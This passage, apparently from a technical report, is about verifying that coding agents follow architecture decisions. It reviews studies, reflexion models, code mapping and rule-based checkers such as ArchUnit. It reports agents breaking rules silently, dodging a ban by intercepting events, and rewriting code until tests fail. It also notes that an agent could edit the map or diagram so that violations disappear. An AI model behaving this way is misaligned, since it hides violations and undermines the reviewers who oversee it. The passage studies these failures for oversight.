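| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 (TypeScript) | 6.9 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 |

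Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for the two strongest models (0.17 to 0.92 points) and matters more for the rest (0.83 to 2.42). The two ranges overlap, and chance could explain a good part of the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored from 7.25 to 9.50 in three runs with the same diagrams. No format was best for all four weaker models, but prose was the worst for three of them, which is some reason to give a cheap model something more structured.

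### Existing code that contradicts the decision

Canedo's agents and those in the 80 *Constraint Decay* tasks started with an empty folder, so existing code could not mislead them. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested the influence of existing code directly. It gave four agents tasks that they could solve in either of two ways, and varied how often and where the existing code used one of them. By default, the agents followed the existing code. When a new task called for the other way, the agents succeeded in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule about which should take priority, compared with 38 of 60 with code examples alone.

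This fits Xu and Wu's finding that agents usually follow a context file over contrary code. In their experiment, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs before following the file. This helps oversight because a person reading the agent's messages can learn that the rule and the code disagree. Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, sometimes went further and rewrote the old code to match the file. It did so in 20 of its 80 runs, 17 of which ended with the project failing its own tests.

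Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the context file over code to how each reaches the model. The context file arrives as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which models learn in training to rank lower. If Xu and Wu are right, the shop's ADRs may carry less weight than its AGENTS.md, because an agent that opens an ADR during a task also receives it as tool output. The agent would then give the old audit files as much weight as Decision 1. Copying Decision 1 into AGENTS.md would be a simple precaution.

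In most short tasks, agents therefore seem to follow an explicit rule even when the existing code contradicts it. Results from real projects are more mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined agents' commits and found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. A team that knows only the average compliance rate could easily miss that its agent ignores a particular rule every time.

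### Keeping to the letter of a rule

One feature in Canedo's task program caused trouble in every format. When somebody comments on a task, the program should notify the person assigned to it. The rules make this awkward:

```
What the notification needs:   the ID of the person assigned to the task
Which service has the ID:      tasks
Which service announces the
new comment on the event bus:  comments
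What the rules forbid:         comments calling tasks, or reading its data
```

The best runs with diagrams solved the problem in the router, which may call any service, so no service had to call another. When the router called the comments service to create the comment, it passed along the assignee's ID so the service could include it in its event.

In runs with the prose description, agents found other ways around the ban. Some intercepted the event, presumably by adding code to catch "comment added" in transit, look up the assignee and fill in the ID. In other runs, the router republished the event with the missing information. Some agents broke the rule without mentioning it.

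Interception avoids direct calls, but the ban on them exists to keep the services independent. The extra code depends on both the tasks and comments services, and someone who later changes either one may not know the code exists. An import checker that looks only for one service importing another would not flag it.

The line between a legitimate solution and a workaround is not always clear. Canedo describes passing the data through the router as a clean solution, yet the LLM judge elsewhere marked runs down for having the router coordinate several services. A rule in the specification for how one service should obtain another's data could have prevented some of this ambiguity.

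Canedo also scored all 90 programs automatically, combining the share of required components and routes present with checks on imports, data ownership and file layout. The correlation between this compliance score and the judge's score for following the constraints was 0.21, so either score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

The low correlation doesn't show whether the automated check or the judge was right. It is partly due to the automated check, which gave so many programs full or nearly full marks that its scores varied little. It even gave 96.8% to the three programs whose agent had never seen the architecture and had built no event bus. The judge was unreliable too. When GPT-5 scored a sample of the same programs, its scores for following the constraints correlated at only 0.37 with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

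In 11 of the 90 runs, the automated check found no violation but the judge gave a score of 5 or less out of 10 for following the constraints. In some of these, one service received another as a parameter when the program started and could then call it without an import statement. This broke both the written rule and its purpose, but the import check missed it. In another run, the judge gave 10 out of 10 to a program in which the check had found a forbidden import.

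### Which causes the experiments can separate

Ignorance of a decision is the easiest effect to isolate, because researchers can run the same task with and without the decision. They can test the influence of code that contradicts a rule by keeping the rule fixed and changing the code around it. Nobody has yet counted how often agents follow a rule's wording but miss its purpose. Canedo's 11 runs come closest, but they mix such cases with plain violations that the checker missed and possible mistakes by the judge.

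The violations that remained after Yu and colleagues revealed the constraints also have mixed causes. An agent may have copied nearby code, misunderstood the constraint, or complied in a way the judges didn't recognise. Some violations fit none of these causes. For example, Llama 3 broke the import rule even though the rule was in its prompt and there was no old code to copy.

In a real project, the patch alone often isn't enough to identify the cause. Patch A contains the same forbidden import whether the agent never read Decision 1 or copied the audit files, so a reviewer would need the agent's session record to see which files it opened. If the agent never saw the decision, the team can add it to AGENTS.md. If the agent copied the audit files, the rule is already there, and the team should mark those files as exceptions or clean them up. The function in storage that runs any command is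 harder to diagnose, because a reviewer has to notice it before asking why the agent wrote it, and a check limited to imports of the driver won't flag it.

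## Reflexion models and how they compare a design with the code

A checker that looks only for imports of the database driver tests one of the shop's decisions. Engineers often also have a sketch of the whole system, with boxes for components and arrows showing which components use which. Each arrow is a claim about the code, and so is each pair of boxes with no arrow between them. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described a way to test all these claims at once. They intended it for engineers who must understand or change a large program and whose sketches of it are almost always inaccurate. The output, called a reflexion model, is the engineer's sketch with each arrow marked as present in or missing from the code, and with unexpected arrows added for uses that the sketch left out.

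### How the comparison works

The method needs a diagram, a list of dependencies and a map between the two.

The diagram, called H for "high-level model", is a set of edges (arrows) between components. The shop's has six:

```
web       -> orders
web       -> customers
orders    -> storage
customers -> storage
customers -> audit
storage   -> database
```

A tool reads the code and produces the list of dependencies, called S for "source model". Each entry is a pair, such as "place_order in src/orders/ calls save in src/storage/". The entries can be function calls, imports or uses of shared variables, depending on what the engineer wants to compare.

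The map assigns code to components. It is an ordered list, and each entry has a pattern on the left and usually one component on the right:

```
src/web/*        -> web
src/orders/*     -> orders
src/customers/*  -> customers
src/storage/*    -> storage
src/audit/*      -> audit
database driver  -> database
```

A program then lifts each dependency to the level of the diagram. It looks up the component at each end and draws an edge between the two, so the call from place_order to save becomes orders→storage. If m(a) stands for the set of components that the map gives for a piece of code a, the set of lifted edges L is:

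```
L = { (x, y) : some (a, b) in S has x in m(a) and y in m(b) }
```

Comparing H with L sorts the edges into three groups:

- **Convergences (H ∩ L):** both the diagram and the code have the edge.
- **Divergences (L \ H):** the code has an edge that the diagram lacks.
- **Absences (H \ L):** the diagram has an edge that the code lacks.

The program also keeps the dependencies behind each lifted edge, so an engineer can select an edge to list the calls and their files. Calls within a component produce an edge from that component to itself. The shop example omits these edges.

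Murphy and colleagues let engineers choose between two ways of reading the map. The usual way, first match, assigns code to the component named in the first entry whose pattern fits. The other, all matches, assigns it to every component with a fitting pattern. Both give the same result for the shop's map because no two of its patterns overlap.

### The three patches in the shop's reflexion model

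We set aside for now the three old audit files that import the driver. The table gives invented counts of the dependencies behind each edge in the existing code, after a correct patch that respects all three decisions, and after each of the agent's patches.

| Edge | Existing code | Correct patch | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web→orders | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| web→customers | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
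| orders→storage | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| customers→storage | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| customers→audit | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| storage→database | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| web→database (not in H) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

Patch A adds the only divergence, and a reviewer who selects that divergence sees the call that caused it. The table assumes that web logs the change by calling an existing function in customers, which calls audit. If web called audit directly, web→audit would be a second divergence, although no decision forbids it. The method treats every edge missing from the diagram as a divergence, so the diagram is stricter than the shop's three decisions.

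Under Patch B, every edge still converges. The only difference from the correct patch is that the count for customers→audit stays at 5 instead of rising to 6. The count also stays at 5 under Patch A, which does log the change through the existing function, so a reviewer can't tell from the count whether a log entry is missing.

Patch C has the same counts as the correct patch because the storage region is in a deployment file and S contains only dependencies from the source code.

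### What a single edge can express

Lifting deliberately discards detail, because nobody can review thousands of dependencies one at a time. In a later study of the gcc compiler, Murphy and colleagues summarised 10,583 calls and variable references on a diagram with five components. One dependency is enough to create an edge in L, and any others that support the same edge only increase its count.

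A diagram can therefore state either that at least one dependency exists between a pair of components or that none does. Decision 1 fits, because it means that no component except storage may depend on the database. Decision 2 doesn't fit, because it concerns every function that changes a customer record. The edge customers→audit would become an absence only if all five calls disappeared, for instance because an agent rewrote the customers component and dropped the logging. The reflexion model would catch this serious mistake, but a rule that only forbids imports would miss it.

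Two extensions from 1997 recover some of the lost detail. The first gives edges types, so that calls and references to shared variables count separately. When the engineer in the gcc study marked every expected edge as "calls", one edge between two compiler stages became an absence because the code contained variable references there but no calls. The untyped model had accepted that edge. Types don't help with Patch B, because the missing dependency is a call, like the five that exist.

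The second extension, tagging, hides an edge that the engineer has already examined. The edge reappears if it changes group (say, from convergence to divergence) or if the dependencies behind it change. For example, the shop's three old audit files produce a divergence, audit→database, that the team knows about. If tagged, this edge would stay hidden until an agent added a fourth such file or the team moved one of the three.

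Tagging also helps a little with Patch B. If the reviewer had tagged all six expected edges, the patch would bring back web→customers and customers→storage, but not customers→audit. A reviewer who knows Decision 2 might wonder why a new save came with no new log call. But many harmless patches would look the same, including any that log through an existing function.

### The original cases and the cost of computing a model

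Murphy and colleagues reported several uses of the method, mostly by engineers who wanted to understand a program before changing it.

| Program | Lines of code | Dependencies | Map entries | Components | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetBSD, a version of Unix (virtual memory only) | 250,000 | 15,657 | 7 | 8 | Overview after a one-hour session |
| Microsoft Excel | 1,200,000 | 119,637 | 971 | 15 | Plan for extracting components, after four weeks |
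| A tool for restructuring programs | 47,000 | 5,855 | 215 | 9 | A few calls that broke the layering |
| A compiler for teaching, in Ada | 4,200 | 72 | 9 | 5 | Unexpected edges between almost all components |

The developer working on NetBSD knew other Unix systems but not this one, and expected the pager, which moves blocks of memory to and from disk, to call the file system. The model showed no such calls (an absence), but it did show calls from the file system to the pager (a divergence). After reading those calls, the developer concluded that the file system had optimisations that relied on information from the pager. The developer's diagram came from general experience, and NetBSD's designers had made a different choice, so neither the absence nor the divergence was a fault.

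In the case closest to conformance checking, an industrial partner compared a 6,000-line subsystem with a design that predated the code, and every edge converged. Murphy and colleagues describe this as unique among their cases.

At the other extreme, the Ada compiler diverged from a conventional compiler design almost everywhere. The researchers wanted to know why students found the compiler hard to change, and the many connections between its parts were a good explanation. The result would have been nearly useless as a list of violations to fix.

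These cases are reports by the method's inventors about people who found it helpful. Nobody counted the violations the models missed, so we can't calculate precision or recall from these cases.

Computing a model takes O(#S × #map × t) time, where #S is the number of dependencies, #map the number of map entries and t the time to compare one piece of code with one pattern. The size of the diagram also affects the time, but it is small enough to ignore. For Excel, looking up both ends of 119,637 dependencies in 971 entries takes up to 232 million comparisons, and an early version of the tool took 40 minutes. The researchers then made the tool cache the result for each piece of code. Excel had only 18,118 distinct pieces, so the maximum fell to about 18 million comparisons and the time to between two and four minutes on 1995 computers. Today, computing time should not prevent anyone from running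 the comparison on every patch an agent submits.

Writing the map takes much longer. The map for Excel had almost 1,000 entries in the 1995 account, and Murphy and colleagues later reported more than 1,600. Even then, much of the mismatch between diagram and code remained unexplored, nearly all of it in parts of Excel that didn't matter for the engineer's task.

### How new code slips past the map

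*To Automatically Map Source Code Entities to Architectural Modules with Naive Bayes* (2021) cites studies that identify the need for a map, rather than a lack of methods or tools, as a major reason companies seldom check conformance. Coding agents add to the work of mapping because they create files, which the map can fail to account for in two ways.

The simpler case is that no map entry covers the code, as with Patch A in the unmapped folder src/account/. The forbidden call then produces no edge, so the patch leaves the reflexion model unchanged. The inventors saw partial maps as an advantage, because the NetBSD developer could ignore most of the operating system and write just seven entries. But partial maps also mean that someone overseeing an agent could miss violations in unmapped code. The inventors' tools could list the code that a model had left out, and running that query on every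 patch would alert a person to src/account/.

The second way is that the wrong pattern matches. One entry in the NetBSD map sent every file with "pager" in its name to the pager component. Suppose the shop's map began with a similar entry for storage, and the agent put its database code in a file named src/web/address_storage.py:

```
*storage*        -> storage
src/web/*        -> web
```

Under first match, the new file belongs only to storage, so its call to the driver maps to storage→database, which is a convergence. The page that calls the new file produces a divergence, web→storage, but the reviewer would have to open the file to discover that it uses the driver. Under all matches, the file belongs to both web and storage, so web→database also appears. However, the reviewer then has to sort out some edges that exist only because a file was counted twice.

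An agent could also write the map entry for its own new folder. This would save work, but it would also let the agent decide which of the folder's dependencies are allowed. If the agent assigned src/account/ to storage, the direct write to the database would count as a convergence. Changes to the map therefore deserve the same review as changes to the diagram.

### Mapping code automatically

Researchers have tried to reduce this work for two decades. *Equipping the Reflexion Method with Automated Clustering* (Christl, Koschke and Storey, 2005) proposed a semi-automatic approach that became known as the Human-Guided Clustering Method, or HuGMe. According to *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?* (Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026), HuGMe scores how strongly an unmapped file is attracted to each component, recommends a place for it and leaves the final decision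 to the architect. Such methods calculate attraction from dependencies on already mapped files, from shared vocabulary, or from both.

InMap, a later tool, can start without any mapped files. It compares the code with natural-language descriptions of the components and recommends matches to the architect, as Sinkala and Herold explain in *Towards Hierarchical Code-to-Architecture Mapping Using Information Retrieval*. Its recall was 0.97 and its precision 0.82, so the architect would have to reject nearly one recommendation in five.

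Newer methods learn from a sample of files that people have mapped by hand. Jabeen and colleagues tested several on ten open-source programs whose files experts had already mapped. They gave each method about 5% of the files as examples (at least 30, and rarely more than about 200). The best, a neural network that combines names, folders and dependencies, placed 92.2% of the remaining files correctly on average. Its score fell to 83.5 out of 100 when every component counted equally, because it did worse on small components.

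A companion study by the same group, *What Carries Architectural Signal?* (Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026), tested how much of this a far simpler rule could achieve. The rule gives each file the most common component among the hand-mapped files in its folder, or in nearby folders if its own has none. It was right for 89% to 100% of files, depending on the program. For five of the ten programs, the table compares the rule with a neural network that also used folder information.

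| Program | Files | Correct, folder rule | Correct, neural network | Files the rule got wrong | Share of those the network got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 18,343 | 97% | 90% | 574 | 20% |
| Lucene | 1,054 | 92% | 97% | 86 | 87% |
| JabRef | 1,013 | 97% | 96% | 27 | 26% |
| Bash | 292 | 92% | 85% | 21 | 26% |
| HDC | 207 | 89% | 87% | 19 | 12.5% |

The network outperformed the rule only on Lucene. A team whose folders follow its architecture can probably skip machine learning and write a map like the shop's, with one line per folder.

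These accuracy figures are less reassuring for code written by agents. The folder rule does well because the experts' assignments matched the folders in these programs. If an agent puts page code in src/storage/, the rule assigns it to storage, and its use of the driver counts as a convergence. Methods that use dependencies may also assign page code to storage if it calls the driver, because the files in storage call it too. Either mistake hides the violation, since storage is allowed to use the driver. Jabeen and colleagues state that their experiments don't establish how well the methods place new files or maintain a map as a program changes.

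Mapping errors also compound, because lifting a dependency correctly requires mapping the files at both ends to the right components. If errors were independent, a map that is right for 90% of files would lift 81% of dependencies correctly (0.9 × 0.9), and one that is right for 70% would lift 49%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures will differ, but a small error rate can still produce many false divergences in a large program.

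An early test used a language model to do the mapping. In *Deductive Software Architecture Recovery via Chain-of-thought Prompting*, Rukmono, Ochoa and Chaudron gave GPT-4 a standard architecture and had it reason step by step about where each piece of an Android mail app belonged. They reported 70% accuracy on 54 classes and 184 methods.

In *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2026) matched the components of 64 design models with those of a standard architecture. They reached 85.8% with GPT-4o, 44.6 percentage points above the best method without a language model. Because they compared design models, the figure doesn't apply directly to source files. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and current models would probably do better.

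Part of the improvement in Tran and colleagues' system comes from a loop in which the model proposes a mapping, a checker lists the places where it breaks the standard architecture's constraints, and the model revises those parts. This makes sense when the aim is to find a mapping under which the design complies, but it would be a bad way to check an agent's patch. The easiest way to remove the divergence in Patch A is to map the offending file to storage, and a loop that revises the map until no violations remain could do that.

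### Checking a running deployment

A model built only from source code can't reveal Patch C, but the comparison also works on information from other sources. Murphy and colleagues point out that their program computes a model without using the meaning of the edges, and they leave it to the engineer to make sure that the edges being compared represent the same kind of relationship. A team could extract a list of data stores and the regions they run in, map each region to "EU" or "outside the EU", and draw a single edge from customer data to "EU". Patch C would then produce a divergence from customer data to "outside the EU".

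The closest existing tool to this is Archer, a prototype by Mamatin and Salov for programs that run on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a system that manages software across many servers. The team describes its intended deployment in a small language, and Archer also displays this description as a diagram. Archer then reads selected facts from the running servers, at intervals or on request, and reports any differences from the description.

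To test Archer, Mamatin and Salov took three tutorial-sized applications and introduced one mismatch at a time, for example by removing a service or changing the number of copies of a program. Archer reported 55 of the 60 expected differences and raised one false alarm. They chose the mismatches to test the comparisons Archer makes, so its recall on real deployments is probably lower.

Archer would not catch Patch C. Depending on how the shop runs its storage, the region could be a value in a configuration object, a property of a storage volume, a rule about which servers may run a program, or part of a custom resource that requests storage from a cloud provider. Archer can check that a program refers to a configuration object but not the values inside it, and it does not compare any of the other three.

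Archer does keep the intended deployment separate from the deployment files, as the check would need to, so an agent that edits a file doesn't also change the standard that the result has to meet. An extended version could include the region. But Archer reports a mismatch only once it exists on the servers and doesn't block anything, so some customer addresses might already be outside the EU when the report arrives.

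### What a reviewer of agents' work gets

For someone reviewing an agent's patch, the useful output is the difference between the reflexion models before and after it. An agent may change forty files, but the reviewer can see in a few seconds that the patch added an edge between two components or removed the last code dependency behind an existing edge. Removals are harder to spot in an ordinary code review because deleted calls can get lost in a long list of edits. The comparison can only show changes in dependencies that the extraction tool finds.

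Someone still has to interpret each divergence. In the University of British Columbia's account of the gcc study, one unexpected edge led from the optimisation stage to the parsing stage. One of the calls behind it was to oballoc, which is in a file the map had assigned to parsing. The 1997 version of the study treats oballoc as a general utility and suggests giving such functions their own component. The remedy was to correct the diagram and the map and leave the code alone. A reviewer of an agent's patch has the same choice of whether to change the code or the diagram and map, and so does the agent if it can edit all three. An agent told to get rid of every divergence could add web→database to the diagram and leave the code as it is.

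A reflexion model also can't show whether the code uses an allowed edge for its intended purpose. Suppose again that the agent adds a function to storage that runs any database command it receives. If web calls this function directly, the model contains web→storage, which isn't in the shop's diagram, so it catches a workaround that a check on driver imports would miss. But if the agent has customers pass the commands along, the calls run from web to customers, from customers to storage and from storage to the database, and all three edges converge. The model then wouldn't reveal that the pages are full of database commands.

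## Rule-based checkers and what they can and cannot see

Unlike a reflexion model, which starts from a diagram of the whole system, a rule-based checker can start from a single decision. The shop's team could write Decision 1 as one rule, run it on every patch, and describe the rest of the design when someone has time.

### How a checker applies a rule

Most checkers work in four steps:

1. The checker parses the code, which turns the text into a structure of imports, classes, functions and calls. Some checkers read source files and others read compiled ones.
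2. It builds a dependency graph, with a node for each file or class and an arrow for each use of one by another.
3. It selects the sources and targets that the rule names, usually by matching folder or package names against a pattern.
4. It reports every arrow that the rule forbids, with the file and often the line.

For Decision 1, the sources are all files outside src/storage/ and the target is the database driver. In the shop's existing code, the checker reports the three old audit files. After Patch A, it also reports the new file in web.

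The patterns in step 3 do the same job as the map in a reflexion model and can hide a violation in the same ways.

### Rule types and the code that no rule mentions

Most of the rules that teams write fall into four types. In the table, E is the set of dependencies, and (a, b) in E means a uses b. S and T are the two groups of code that the rule names.

| Type | Example | The check fails if | Code that no rule mentions |
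|---|---|---|---|
| Must not use | web must not use the driver | some (a, b) in E has a in S and b in T | May use the driver |
| Only these may use | Only storage may use the driver | some (a, b) in E has a outside S and b in T | May not use the driver |
| Must use | Classes that edit customer records must use audit | some a in S has no (a, b) in E with b in T | Has no obligation |
| No cycles | No component may depend on itself through others | a chain of dependencies leads from one component through another and back | Doesn't count unless it belongs to a component |

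The last column matters when an agent creates a folder such as src/account/. An "only" rule covers the new folder, but a rule that bans just web doesn't. A "must use" rule covers new code only if its selection matches that code. For example, a rule that selects classes whose names end in "Service" doesn't apply if the agent calls its new class AddressEditor.

A set of rules also needs a default for dependencies that none of them mentions. The test manual in *Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2015) describes two defaults. The non-restricting principle allows these dependencies, while the restricting principle, used in reflexion models, forbids them. According to the manual, testers should write their rules differently for the two kinds of tool, because a restricting tool would otherwise report every dependency the rules don't list.

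The restricting default partly makes up for its noise by alerting people when an agent adds a component. A new folder produces reports until somebody decides what it may use. With the non-restricting default, the folder can go unnoticed for months.

Unlike most rules, a ban on cycles can be applied by a team that hasn't recorded any design. Suppose an agent makes the storage component call the customers component to format an address. Customers already calls storage, so neither component can now change or run without the other. None of the shop's decisions forbids the new call, but a cycle check would report it.

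### Matrices, queries, constraint languages and test libraries

Tools differ mainly in how people write the rules and view the results. A dependency-structure matrix shows the whole graph as a square table. Each column is a component that uses others, and each row is a component that others use. After Patch A, and with the old audit files set aside, the shop's matrix looks like this:

| | web | orders | customers | audit | storage | database |
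|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **web** | – | | | | | |
| **orders** | 14 | – | | | | |
| **customers** | 10 | | – | | | |
| **audit** | | | 5 | – | | |
| **storage** | | 11 | 6 | | – | |
| **database** | **1** | | | | 8 | – |

Every number lies below the diagonal, so there are no cycles. If storage began to call customers, a number would appear above the diagonal, and no reordering of the components would bring all the numbers below it again. The matrix makes that kind of problem easy to spot, even in a system with hundreds of components. Patch A's entry is in an ordinary position, though, and nothing about the pattern marks it as wrong. For that the team needs a rule. Lattix's Dependency Manager, a commercial tool built around such matrices, has rules of two forms, and later rules make exceptions to earlier ones:

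```
$root    cannot-use  java.sql
storage  can-use     java.sql
```

The first line bans the whole program ($root) from using java.sql, Java's standard package for talking to databases. The second exempts storage. The language was easy to learn, but in 2010 it couldn't select classes by a pattern in their names or by the interface they implement (an interface is a list of functions that a class must provide). A team that wanted to allow all classes of some kind had to list each one and update the list for every new class. An agent that adds classes daily would quickly make such a list out of date.

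Code query languages store the facts about a program in a database, and each rule is a query that returns the violations. Semmle's .QL, which later became GitHub's CodeQL, has a syntax like that of database queries and can follow calls or inheritance through any number of steps. This makes code query languages the most expressive of the four families. However, each rule is in effect a small program that somebody has to write and maintain, and a list of query results shows the system less clearly than a matrix does.

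Constraint languages are a compromise. In DCL, the Dependency Constraint Language, Decision 1 takes roughly three lines:

```
module Storage: shop.storage.*
module Driver:  java.sql.*
only Storage can-depend Driver
```

DCL can also restrict each kind of dependency separately. For example, a team could let any component handle objects of a class but allow only one component to create them.

In test libraries, the rules are part of the project's own code or configuration. ArchUnit does this for Java, and its rules run along with the other tests. For JavaScript and TypeScript, dependency-cruiser reads rules from a configuration file:

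```
forbidden: [{
  name: "only-storage-uses-the-driver",
  severity: "error",
  from: { path: "^src/", pathNot: "^src/storage/" },
  to:   { path: "node_modules/pg/" }
}]
```

Here pg is a driver for the PostgreSQL database. The severity line is easy to forget. Without it, dependency-cruiser treats a violation as a warning and the command still finishes successfully, so an agent may well assume it can move on. Besides forbidden dependencies, the configuration can list allowed ones (the restricting default) and required ones.

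### How rules compare with reflexion models

Knodel and Popescu (2007), in *A comparison of static architecture compliance checking approaches*, assessed reflexion models and two kinds of rule on 13 dimensions of applicability. Relation conformance rules state whether one component may use another, much like the rules above. Component access rules define a component's ports, the only parts of it that other components may call. They tested all three approaches on an air-traffic-control prototype, using the same tool. This kept differences between tools out of the comparison, but the results come from only one implementation of each approach. They gave guidance on when to use each approach and didn't name a general winner.

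A team can get a first result from one rule written in an afternoon, whereas a reflexion model first needs a diagram of components and their expected dependencies, plus a map from source code to those components. But the diagram also covers dependencies that nobody thought to forbid, such as web calling audit directly.

Rules can also distinguish dependencies that are allowed from those that are required. A reflexion model reports an absence whenever the code lacks a dependency shown in the model, even if the team meant only to allow it. Suppose every component may use a package of small utilities, and an agent's cleanup removes the last such use from the orders component. The reflexion model would report an absence although nobody did anything wrong, while a rule that only allows the dependency would produce no report.

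### Decision 1 as an ArchUnit rule

If the shop were written in Java, with packages such as shop.web and shop.storage, its team could enforce Decision 1 with this test:

```java
@AnalyzeClasses(packages = "shop")
class ArchitectureTest {

    @ArchTest
    static final ArchRule only_storage_uses_the_driver =
        noClasses().that().resideOutsideOfPackage("shop.storage..")
            .should().dependOnClassesThat()
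            .resideInAnyPackage("java.sql..", "javax.sql..",
                                "org.postgresql..")
            .because("ADR 1 keeps the database replaceable");
}
```

The two dots after a package name include everything nested inside it. The target needs three packages because Java programs seldom name a particular driver. They use the standard classes in java.sql, which pass the work to whichever driver the program has loaded. A rule that banned only org.postgresql would seem to enforce Decision 1 but would miss most violations, probably including Patch A.

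With Patch A, the test fails. The report repeats the rule and its reason, followed by lines such as this one:

```
Method <shop.web.AddressForm.save(long, java.lang.String)> calls method
<java.sql.Connection.prepareStatement(java.lang.String)>
in (AddressForm.java:41)
```

An agent that runs the tests before finishing now has a failure to fix, and the message includes the location and the reason.

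Patch B passes because its code uses storage properly and Decision 1 has nothing to do with logging. Patch C passes because ArchUnit reads compiled Java classes, and the storage region is set in a deployment file. A tool such as Open Policy Agent, which tests configuration files against written policies, could compare the region with a list of EU regions, but the team would then have a second set of rules in a different language.

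### Decision 2 as a "must use" rule

Decision 2 requires something, so the natural choice is a "must use" rule. In ArchUnit it might be:

```java
classes().that().resideInAPackage("shop.customers..")
    .and().haveSimpleNameEndingWith("Records")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("shop.audit..")
```

Suppose Patch B adds its new function to an existing class:

```java
class CustomerRecords {
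    private final Storage storage;
    private final AuditLog audit;

    void changeName(long id, String name) {
        storage.saveName(id, name);
        audit.record(id, "name changed");
    }

    void changeAddress(long id, String address) {   // new in Patch B
        storage.saveAddress(id, address);
    }
}
```

The rule passes because it requires each selected class to have at least one dependency on audit, and changeName provides one. Even if the agent also deleted the call in changeName, the rule would still pass, because the class would still have a field of type AuditLog, which ArchUnit counts as a dependency.

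The team can make the rule finer. ArchUnit accepts custom conditions, so the team could require that every function which calls a save function in storage also calls audit. Or it could write a query that follows calls through any number of steps and reports functions from which audit is unreachable. Each version handles some code correctly and fails on other code:

| New code in changeAddress | One dependency per class | One direct call per function | Query that follows calls |
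|---|---|---|---|
| Never logs (Patch B) | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| Logs through a helper function | Passes | False alarm | Passes |
| Logs only when support staff make the change | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three fail on the third row because they check whether a call exists in the code, while Decision 2 is about what happens each time the function runs. A more elaborate analysis can examine every path through a function, but it is harder to write and slower to run, and it still depends on someone correctly listing which storage functions change customer records.

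The shop could instead restructure its code so that a simpler rule is enough. It could create one class, CustomerChanges, with a single function that saves a record and logs the change. The team would then add a rule that only CustomerChanges may call the storage functions that save customer data, so all other code that edits customers would have to go through it. Patch B would break this rule by calling storage from the wrong class, and the checker would report it as reliably as it reports Patch A. A person would have to read the function in CustomerChanges carefully, and again whenever it changes.

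This works for many decisions of the form "whenever X happens, Y must happen too", such as checking a user's permissions before showing data. It takes design effort and requires moving existing code. But a team that expects agents to write most of its features may find the effort worthwhile, since an agent could forget the call in any new feature.

### Dependencies that the tools miss

A rule can only catch violations that appear in the tool's dependency graph, and these graphs have gaps. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2016) tested ten tools on a Java program written for the purpose, with 34 types of dependency. The tools reported 77% of the dependencies on average, but results varied widely between tools, and all ten had room to improve.

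The researchers' manual describes 64 test cases in which a small class breaks a rule through one type of dependency. Copies of these classes appear in packages that no rule restricts, so any report about a copy is a false alarm. In real code, one use of a class usually involves several dependencies, such as an import, a variable declaration and a call. To isolate one type of dependency, many of the test classes inherit their variables from a common parent class, which holds the imports and declarations.

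A second test used FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. On average, the tools reported 72% of the 109 dependencies from one large class, ScriptingEngine, to the program's main package. The scoring was lenient, because if a function accessed the same class five times and a tool reported only one of those accesses, all five counted as found.

These figures probably understate how well the tools would catch a violation like Patch A. A rule fails if the tool detects just one dependency between the two components. Web's new code would import the driver's classes, declare variables of their types and call several of their functions, so a tool that missed a quarter of these would still report the patch. Missed dependencies matter more when only a single line links two components.

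The manual's list of dependencies in ScriptingEngine also allows a rough estimate of what a checker would miss if it read only import lines. ScriptingEngine uses 17 classes from the main package, and it imports 10 of them. It reaches the other seven without an import, for instance by calling a function that returns an object of some class and then using that object. The shop could have the same problem. Suppose storage has a function that returns an open database connection, and an agent writes this in web:

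```java
storage.openConnection().prepareStatement("UPDATE customers SET ...")
```

The file does not import java.sql. ArchUnit would still report the violation, because the compiled call contains the full name of the Connection class. In the JavaScript version of the shop, dependency-cruiser would miss it, because the tool records only which file imports which. The team could catch it by adding a rule that web must not import storage.

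Checkers that read compiled Java classes also miss some dependencies. When a program uses a constant from another class, such as the number that java.sql assigns to text columns, the compiler usually copies the value and drops the reference. It also drops unused imports. Neither case does much harm in the shop, but Pruijt and colleagues included both in the benchmark. They also identified ten types of dependency that were hard to detect, and counted them in five open-source systems to show that real programs contain them. The tests are about a decade old and predate ArchUnit, so the percentages don't describe current tools.

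### Connections that leave no dependency in the code

Better parsing would fix some of these gaps, but some connections between components don't appear in the code in a form that any parser could find reliably.

**Dependency injection** means that a class receives the objects it needs from outside instead of creating them. Web might require any object that implements an interface called AddressStore. When the program starts, a framework reads a configuration and supplies an object that writes straight to the database. The graph has an arrow from web to the interface but none from web to the object. A checker can guess at the missing arrow. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Indirect Dependencies* describes an analysis that does this in the similar case of a call through a parent class, by adding an arrow to any subclass whose version of the function might run. This finds more real connections but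 also adds some that never occur, which can cause false alarms.

Reflection lets a running program look up a class by name, and the program may assemble that name from parts or read it from a file. Krahn and Rumpe (2014), in *Towards Enabling Architectural Refactorings through Source Code Annotations*, list reflection and late binding (choosing which version of a function to call only at run time) among the reasons static analysis can't determine the dependencies of arbitrary applications. They proposed that developers mark each class with the component it belongs to, and also mark each function that connects components. A program can compare those marks with the design, but a person has to check that the marks are true. If an agent writes both the code and the marks, a reviewer would have to do that check on every patch.

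**SQL text** hides dependencies on data. Programs usually contain SQL, the language for database commands, as plain text. If orders sends `SELECT email FROM customers` through storage, it depends on how the customers component arranges its table, and a change to that table can break orders. An import checker finds only that orders imports storage, which the shop allows.

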